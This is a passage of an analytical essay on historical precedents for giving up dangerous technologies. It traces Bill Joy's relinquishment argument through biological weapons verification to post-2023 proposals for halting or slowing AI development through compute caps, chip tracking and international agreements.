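Chemical weapons are easier to account for than biological ones. An army needs a large stock of them, and a stock that inspectors have seen destroyed is gone. The organisms used in biological weapons reproduce, so a state could destroy everything it had declared and grow a new stock from a small sample. A biological inspectorate would probably achieve less than the chemical one, even with the same powers.

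### One nuclear test and one laboratory

Joy's principle that a ban is as hard to check as forbidden work is to tell from legitimate work explains why he thought governments had faced a simpler problem in 1945. Military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate then, and radioactivity was easy to measure. A single nuclear test and a single biological laboratory illustrate the difference:

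| | A nuclear test | A biological laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can detect | Shock waves in the ground, and often radioactive gas | A building with staff and deliveries |
| Lawful work that looks the same | Almost none | Vaccine development, diagnosis, defensive research |
| What inspectors have to establish | That a nuclear explosion happened | What the staff intend to do with the organisms |

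More than 20 monitoring stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although it was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests made verification easier by banning every nuclear explosion, including those for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, so monitors don't have to determine an explosion's purpose. A biological ban could avoid the question of purpose only by forbidding peaceful work too.

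Inspectors can look for things in a laboratory that do not fit its stated purpose. In 1995 United Nations inspectors exposed Iraq's past biological weapons program partly by noticing that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. But Iraq had lost a war and had to accept searches that few other countries would allow.

False alarms make Joy's principle more serious than it sounds. If 10 of 10,000 laboratories were breaking the rules, inspectors who identified eight of them and wrongly suspected one honest laboratory in 1,000 would have about 10 false alarms to investigate along with the eight real cases. If honest work looked so much like forbidden work that they suspected one honest laboratory in 20, they would have about 500 false alarms. Governments would then have to choose between accusing many innocent scientists and ignoring most of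 the warnings.

### Joy's requirements

Joy called verification difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem. He wanted a system like the one proposed for biological weapons, but on an "unprecedented scale", because genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were mainly commercial. When his essay appeared in April 2000, the biological weapons system existed only as a draft protocol. The United States rejected the protocol fifteen months later, so nobody has tested the model he relied on.

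Bill Joy's first requirement was transparency, at physical sites and online. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Inspectors can't detect software by its radiation, as they can nuclear material, which is one reason later proposals for verifying limits on AI concentrate on chips.

He also wanted to protect trade secrets so that companies would tolerate inspectors. He suggested new forms of intellectual property protection but did not describe any. Chemical inspections partly address the problem by letting a company cover sensitive equipment if it finds another way to show that it is complying. This works well when inspectors only need to count containers, but less well in a biotechnology company, where the valuable secret may be the organism they need to examine.

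Finally, scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations "even at high personal cost". An oath helps only if people recognize that they are breaking it, and Soviet scientists who believed the Americans were cheating could think of their work as defending their country.

Whistleblowers exposed the Soviet program, although the first senior one came forward 14 years after the convention took effect. They are more likely to expose large programs than small ones. If each employee has a 1 in 100,000 chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 26 percent in a program with 30,000 employees, but about 0.01 percent in a group of ten. Joy was most worried about individuals and small groups, whom whistleblowers are least likely to expose.

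### Hughes's objection

James Hughes objects that states gave up biological weapons but kept the science, so Joy's example does not show that anyone can relinquish a whole field such as genetics or nanotechnology. The history supports him. Nixon expected defensive research to produce new immunizations for the whole world, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center. American biologists were joining DNA from different organisms within a few years of the renunciation.

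The best reply is that Joy did not need an example of a whole field being given up, because he mostly wrote about giving up certain technologies within a field. The United States also abandoned a line of research when it gave up biological weapons. It had a large, working program, but it stopped developing the weapons and destroyed its stockpile. Meselson stresses that it renounced even the option of having them.

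If this reply is right, the American decision is still an example of fine-grained relinquishment, but verification looks harder. Because every country kept the science, the Soviet Union could run much of its program through an organization that claimed to make medicines. The reply also doesn't support Joy's more ambitious idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge itself, since American scientists kept what they had learned from the weapons program and the convention allows them to learn more.

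## What advocates of halting AI took from these precedents

Joy had one main example of successful relinquishment, the American decision to abandon biological weapons. By 2023, advocates of halting AI had dozens. They borrowed from some of these by name. Other proposals merely resemble earlier ones, which does not prove borrowing, because people who fear an experiment usually ask others to postpone it. For example, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) points out that calls for a moratorium on some AI research parallel earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments.

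The link with Asilomar is documented. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace, which found that concerns about AI resembled those of the biologists, since both involved new risks that were hard to reason about. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other global risks, held an AI conference at Asilomar, and its open letter of March 2023 cites the principles from that conference. The letter does not mention Joy. One signatory, the historian George Dyson, had written a book named after Butler's 1863 letter, and Joy's essay quotes that book, but this is evidence of little more than shared reading.

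### The essays of 2022

Joy's influence is clearest in Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken*, which opens with Joy's essay. Maas thought Joy's picture of the dangers was partly out of date, but he thought it was important to ask, as Joy had, whether people could give up a powerful technology if survival required it. Most writers on long-term risks had assumed that military and economic competition made this impossible, but Maas collected historical cases that suggested otherwise. He recommended studying restraint as a backup, though he did not think anyone should restrain AI yet.

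Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, made a stronger case in late 2022. She complained that people who worried about AI applied a double standard. They had spent years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet they dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious because it would mean coordinating many people.

Grace also denied that valuable technologies always arrive quickly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that a useful technology can be delayed when hardly anyone is working on it. It is weaker evidence about AI, which has had plenty of money and talent since well before 2022.

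Her main argument concerned arms races. Suppose that building a weapon costs one unit, and that anyone who out-builds a rival takes the rival's ten units. Building is then always the better choice. Now suppose that the weapon is an AI with a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, which costs each side its ten units. The expected results for one side are:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
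| **This side abstains** | 0 | −10 |
| **This side builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each side now does best to copy the other. With a risk of *p*, building against a rival who abstains has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 45 percent. Abstaining while the rival builds makes sense only if the risk is above 90 percent. Grace stressed that she had made up the payoffs. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the 45 percent threshold would fall to about 8 percent.

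Vinge's argument about competition has the same weakness when governments are frightened. But the players have to believe in the danger, and a company that puts the risk at 2 percent will build in either version of Grace's game. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also objected that efforts to slow AI would probably fall hardest on the developers who cared most about safety, as Max More had argued about Joy's proposal in 2000.

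### The four examples in the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Roman Yampolskiy, whose survey with Sotala eight years earlier had found relinquishment unviable.

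The letter argued that society had already "hit pause" on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. A footnote listed four examples without discussing them: human cloning, human germline modification (heritable editing), gain-of-function research and eugenics.

Cloning is a good example of lasting restraint, but most of the bans have no end date, so it is a poor example of a pause. The bans have also faced little pressure because cloning is medically dangerous and demand for it is low.

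Similarly, most governments with a policy on germline modification had prohibited it before anyone could do it well. He Jiankui's experiment showed that one determined scientist could break the rules, and that the rules could survive a violation. AI companies, by contrast, were already selling the technology that the letter's signatories wanted them to stop improving.

The American government's 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research comes closest to what the letter asked for, since it lasted only until the government had a policy for reviewing the experiments. But the pause covered only federal money, and the research could resume when it ended, more than five years before the letter appeared in March 2023.

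Eugenics is the weakest of the four precedents. It was more a set of policies for breeding supposedly better people than a technology, and governments carried it out on a large scale before they gave it up. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. American states went on to sterilize more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000. Japan kept its eugenic law until 1996. Most governments stopped because people came to see the policy as cruel and the science as bad, but that took decades, and there were a great many victims by then. The history shows that a respectable practice can become taboo, but it isn't an example of anyone pausing a technology in time to prevent a catastrophe.

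The Future of Life Institute offered a better precedent in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which pointed doubters to Asilomar. The biologists' pause lasted about as long as the proposed one, affected few laboratories, and ended with safety rules. However, the biologists who called for it were giving up their own experiments. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 letter, and no leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, who did sign, had incorporated a new AI company the same month.

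The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The short duration made the pause safer to accept but limited what it could achieve, and the institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gave nearly the same list in a later essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), but replaced gain-of-function research with advanced biological weapons. He no longer called these technologies paused, and wrote that humanity had chosen not to develop them or had "chosen to cease advancing" them. This wording describes cloning more accurately. But the new example is also flawed, because the Soviet Union developed advanced biological weapons after promising not to.

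### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a failed attempt to relinquish AI would be worse than no attempt. On 29 March 2023 he called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He thought the open letter asked for too little, so he had not signed it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would agree to shut down the large clusters of chips that train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall over the years as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data center, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, so he added a note explaining that he meant conventional strikes that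 might provoke nuclear retaliation.

This was Yudkowsky's second large change of policy. MIRI, the institute he co-founded in 2000, recalled in a 2024 strategy update that its first goal was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky soon concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem of making an AI's goals compatible with human interests. In December 2020 it admitted that its latest research effort had "largely failed". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in a post that was only ostensibly a joke.

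MIRI says it turned to policy for two reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also gained some hope in politics, because the public and officials took the danger more seriously than it had predicted.

Yudkowsky came to support a halt mainly because he came to see making an AI friendly as much harder. In 2001 he expected it to take less than a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the project. In 2023 he thought it could easily take 30 years. He had also worried that a ban would take the lead away from careful developers, but by 2023 he did not think the leaders had any workable plan, so it mattered less if they lost their lead.

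Yudkowsky's 2001 example, which used invented odds, shows how much the case for relinquishment depends on the risk of the alternative. In it, a plan that would remove all risk but was unlikely to succeed left a total risk of 85.5 percent, far worse than the alternative's 20 percent. If the alternative's risk were 95 percent, the same plan would be the better choice. A reader who thinks alignment is merely difficult can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about relinquishment in 2001 and reject what he wrote in 2023.

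Yudkowsky was still not optimistic about getting billions of people to agree. He wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and that he had spent twenty years looking for other options. The proposal relied on force instead of consent to deal with holdouts, and he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He thought that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons by 1990, but some historians argue that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret program.

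Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, relies mostly on examples of regulated industries. Private companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, for example, and American states license even hairdressers. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this regulation is excessive, but that it would be absurd to restrain medicine and housing and not a machine that could kill everyone. Their examples are good evidence that governments can slow an industry. Most are not examples of relinquishment, though, because the regulated activity continues, as drug development does.

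*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same supplement, cites nuclear nonproliferation and the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for enforcement. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, says its authors are "persistently unable to update their priors". That may be true of their view of the danger, but Yudkowsky's view of what to do about it has changed a great deal.

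### Lists of abandoned technologies

Maas made one of three efforts to find better precedents, which used quite different methods. He compiled a long list of candidate cases and described the work as unfinished. He distinguished technologies that arrived late from those that people considered and then dropped. Mechanized sawmills came to England centuries late, partly because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The dropped projects include weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

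AI Impacts looked at fewer cases in more depth. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes three studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, who had looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from:

- **Geoengineering:** Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
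- **Nuclear power:** Safety rules multiplied the cost of building an American plant by about ten. With fewer plants going up, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.
- **Human challenge trials:** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

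Korzekwa concluded that social norms can be strong enough to outweigh very large benefits, especially when regulations back them up. A few respected scientists can also shift a norm. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators also add to caution, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something useful.

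Charlie Harrison studied protest in 2023. He argued that AI should be compared with technologies that had similar commercial and strategic forces behind them, and not with electricity or the printing press, which started with individual tinkerers. For each decision he estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to its probability:

| Decision | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
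| Harvard's cancellation of a geoengineering experiment over Sweden | 30–60 points |
| Europe's halt to new approvals of modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move toward nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans in the late 1970s on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |

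These figures are educated guesses, since Harrison spent only a few hours on each case. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. His finding that protesters sometimes beat large companies is still believable, because Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops is hard to explain without the protesters. The geoengineering case is less relevant to AI, since a university is easier to embarrass than a corporation that has invested billions of dollars. Harrison noted that by this logic the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities had a larger role.

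### The selection problem

Maas warned that cases of restraint are easy to overlook. People remember weapons that armies used and treaties that failed, while a technology nobody built gets a footnote or leaves no record. Secret programs may have ended without outsiders learning of them. Even when records survive, later readers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, because nobody built it. Counts of known cases may therefore understate how often restraint occurred.

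There is also a problem in the other direction, because all three researchers looked for cases of restraint, which cannot show how often restraint fails. Suppose people strongly wanted 100 technologies and gave up ten of them, and had little use for another 1,000 and gave up 500. A complete list of abandoned technologies would have 510 entries and look very encouraging, but only ten would resemble AI, and the rate of restraint for technologies like it would be 10 percent. If ten more strongly desired technologies had disappeared without a record, the rate would rise to 20 out of 110, or about 18 percent.

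Many entries on Maas's list do look like technologies that people had little use for. Long-range missiles made the nuclear-powered bomber unnecessary. In 1963 the United States put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then dropped the idea because communications satellites worked better. It also gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles in 1964, but Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown one. So a technology can look abandoned for sixty years and then attract someone with different needs.

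Maas was surely right to reply that motives were often mixed, and that fear, treaties or public pressure mattered in some cases. The useful cases are those in which somebody still wanted the technology and could have built it. Sweden's nuclear weapons program meets that test fairly well, since the country was able to build a bomb by the late 1950s, although its leaders also came to doubt that a small arsenal would make it safer.

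Geoengineering only partly meets the test. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about his cases was whether anyone in particular stood to gain. Cooling the planet could be worth trillions to humanity but earn nothing for the company that did it. That may be changing. In 2025, a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million to develop the technology, which it hopes to sell to governments.

### Chips instead of knowledge

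Advocates of halting AI kept much of Joy's argument. They too fear human extinction and a race that nobody can leave alone, and they look to arms control for models. They changed most of the practical details:

| | Joy in 2000 | Typical halt proposals since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Certain kinds of knowledge | Large training runs, and usually some research |
| Who has to agree | People "as a species" | A few companies or the leading states first, then everyone |
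| When it ends | Not stated | When there is good reason to think AI is safe |
| How to check | Open laboratories, an oath, whistleblowers | Chip tracking and monitored data centers as well as whistleblowers |

The most important change is that advocates target compute rather than knowledge. The Future of Life Institute explained that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for the resulting system's power. Inspectors can also count chips, and Vermeer found in his four historical cases that physical assets are far easier to govern than ideas. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) applied this approach in a draft moratorium on training above a set amount of computation.

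Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written one of the most detailed plans. They work at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
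- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train its equal from scratch in the same way. The limit on chips also helps enforce the limit on training, because a single hidden cluster of legal size could not quickly train a forbidden model. Sixteen H100s running at half speed do about 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24.

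Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 after about four years at the slow rate, or 13 months at the fast one. He therefore concludes that a halt of more than a few months would also need restrictions on research. *If Anyone Builds It* advocates a research ban for the same reason.

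Limits on compute delay AI development, but a long halt also requires limits on knowledge, the hardest part of Joy's proposal. Peter Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly. He notes that few people can advance the most capable systems, so a government would have trouble recruiting them for a secret project unnoticed. Interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did the research. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

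The smaller number of participants also depends partly on the halt being short. The 2023 letter needed only a handful of companies because it asked for only six months. According to Scher and colleagues, an American halt might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an agreement between the two countries alone might gain a couple of years. A longer halt would have to be worldwide.

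Such an agreement would raise old questions about fairness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, and that a group led by Boudreaux thinks rivals will never consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Under the MIRI plan, the United States would give up its lead, but it and China would be in charge of everyone else.

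Advocates also differ in how much they claim for their precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on nuclear and chemical inspections and on export controls, but acknowledges that no existing regime governs compute as it proposes. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher added the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, but told the audience to conclude only that people had done similar things before "to some extent", a claim more cautious than the 2023 letter's and easier to defend.

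### When a halt would end

Joy never explained when his limits should end. The 2023 letter called for safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes lifting a halt once humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher et al.).

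The statement's two conditions resemble those that Eric Lander's group proposed for heritable genome editing in 2019, and both proposals are vague about how much agreement is enough. Nothing in the statement shows that its drafters borrowed the conditions from Lander's group. The conditions are demanding, since scientists would have to agree about machines that nobody had yet built. They are also more democratic than the rule at Asilomar, where the scientists decided for themselves.

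MIRI admits that officials may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume. *If Anyone Builds It* also accepts that monitoring cannot last forever. As an alternative, Soares proposed making people more intelligent first and leaving the alignment problem to them. If the enhancement involved editing embryos, though, it would require lifting one of the prohibitions that the 2023 letter cited as a precedent.

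The economist Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary halt on AI could become permanent in practice, because nobody can strictly prove that a new AI is safe and officials would therefore keep extending the halt. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, for example, had led to a complete exit from nuclear power. Barnett distinguished moratoria that ended quickly, such as those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function funding in 2014, from those that became indefinite bans, such as those on cloning, heritable editing and above-ground nuclear tests. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years without a fixed end date.

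Matthew Barnett's division of halts into two kinds is useful, but a halt can change from one kind to the other. The US government again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in 2025 and replaced the suspension with a prohibition in 2026. A halt can also collapse, as the one on nuclear testing did. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but France carried out its first test in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and soon set off the largest bomb in history. The test ban treaty followed in 1963. For AI, a halt that collapses could be worse than either of Barnett's two kinds, particularly if chips had accumulated during the halt and developers could suddenly use them all.

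He also thought a long halt would probably require a world government or a global police state. Governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. Computing would also keep getting cheaper, so even if a ban on hardware raised prices about tenfold, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within a decade.

Heninger disagreed. He asked what someone in 1978 would have expected if told that the United States would start up almost no newly planned nuclear plants for 45 years. They might have guessed a war or a dictatorship, but regulations made the plants too expensive and the rest of the economy carried on. His argument is good for the next few decades, while advanced AI still needs large data centers. It is much weaker for a halt lasting centuries, and Heninger noted that most of the historical evidence covers only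 about 50 years.

### The value of AI

Critics can accept every precedent and still argue that AI is worth more than the technologies people gave up. Few parents have a use for cloning, but a better AI model can earn money as soon as it is finished. Korzekwa expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, and noted that Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Armies also want AI. Maas listed some conditions that had helped people abandon technologies in the past, such as a long, uncertain development path with nothing profitable along the way, or control by a single institution. He thought these were absent or weaker for AI.

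Matthew Barnett added that a long delay could harm people who are alive now. AI might make them much richer and speed up cures for disease and aging, so many of them could die sooner if it is long delayed. Max More had made the same objection to Joy.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. This would be decisive if companies had to choose between today's AI and a fatal machine, but each new model is a little more useful than the last, and nobody knows which one will be too dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* would let people keep current chatbots and allow supervised medical AI, so a halt would sacrifice less. Developers would still give up every profitable and harmless improvement between current systems and the dangerous ones.

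Korzekwa raised another problem with the nuclear power precedent. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. But a single AI system might endanger the whole world, so restraint that worked as well as it did for nuclear power might be inadequate.

### Delay in 2026

Some recent proposals ask for delay instead of a halt. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look*, the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and reveal nearly everything about their work except the models. Rodriguez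 and Cox describe a cautious decade of alignment work, during which the technology's power would be spread widely and people could still reverse course.

Plan A is closer to Bostrom's differential technological development than to Joy's relinquishment, since it assumes that the technology will arrive and tries to have the protections ready first. Developers would also have to give up less. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". But a slowdown may be harder to verify than a halt, because inspectors have to judge how fast each company is moving, while under a halt any large training run is a violation.

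Peter Barnett asks for even less. He wants governments to preserve their ability to stop AI later, whether or not they ever use it, by tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated. This would suit officials who are unsure about the danger. But it depends on them noticing when they need to stop AI, and he warns that they may not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it.
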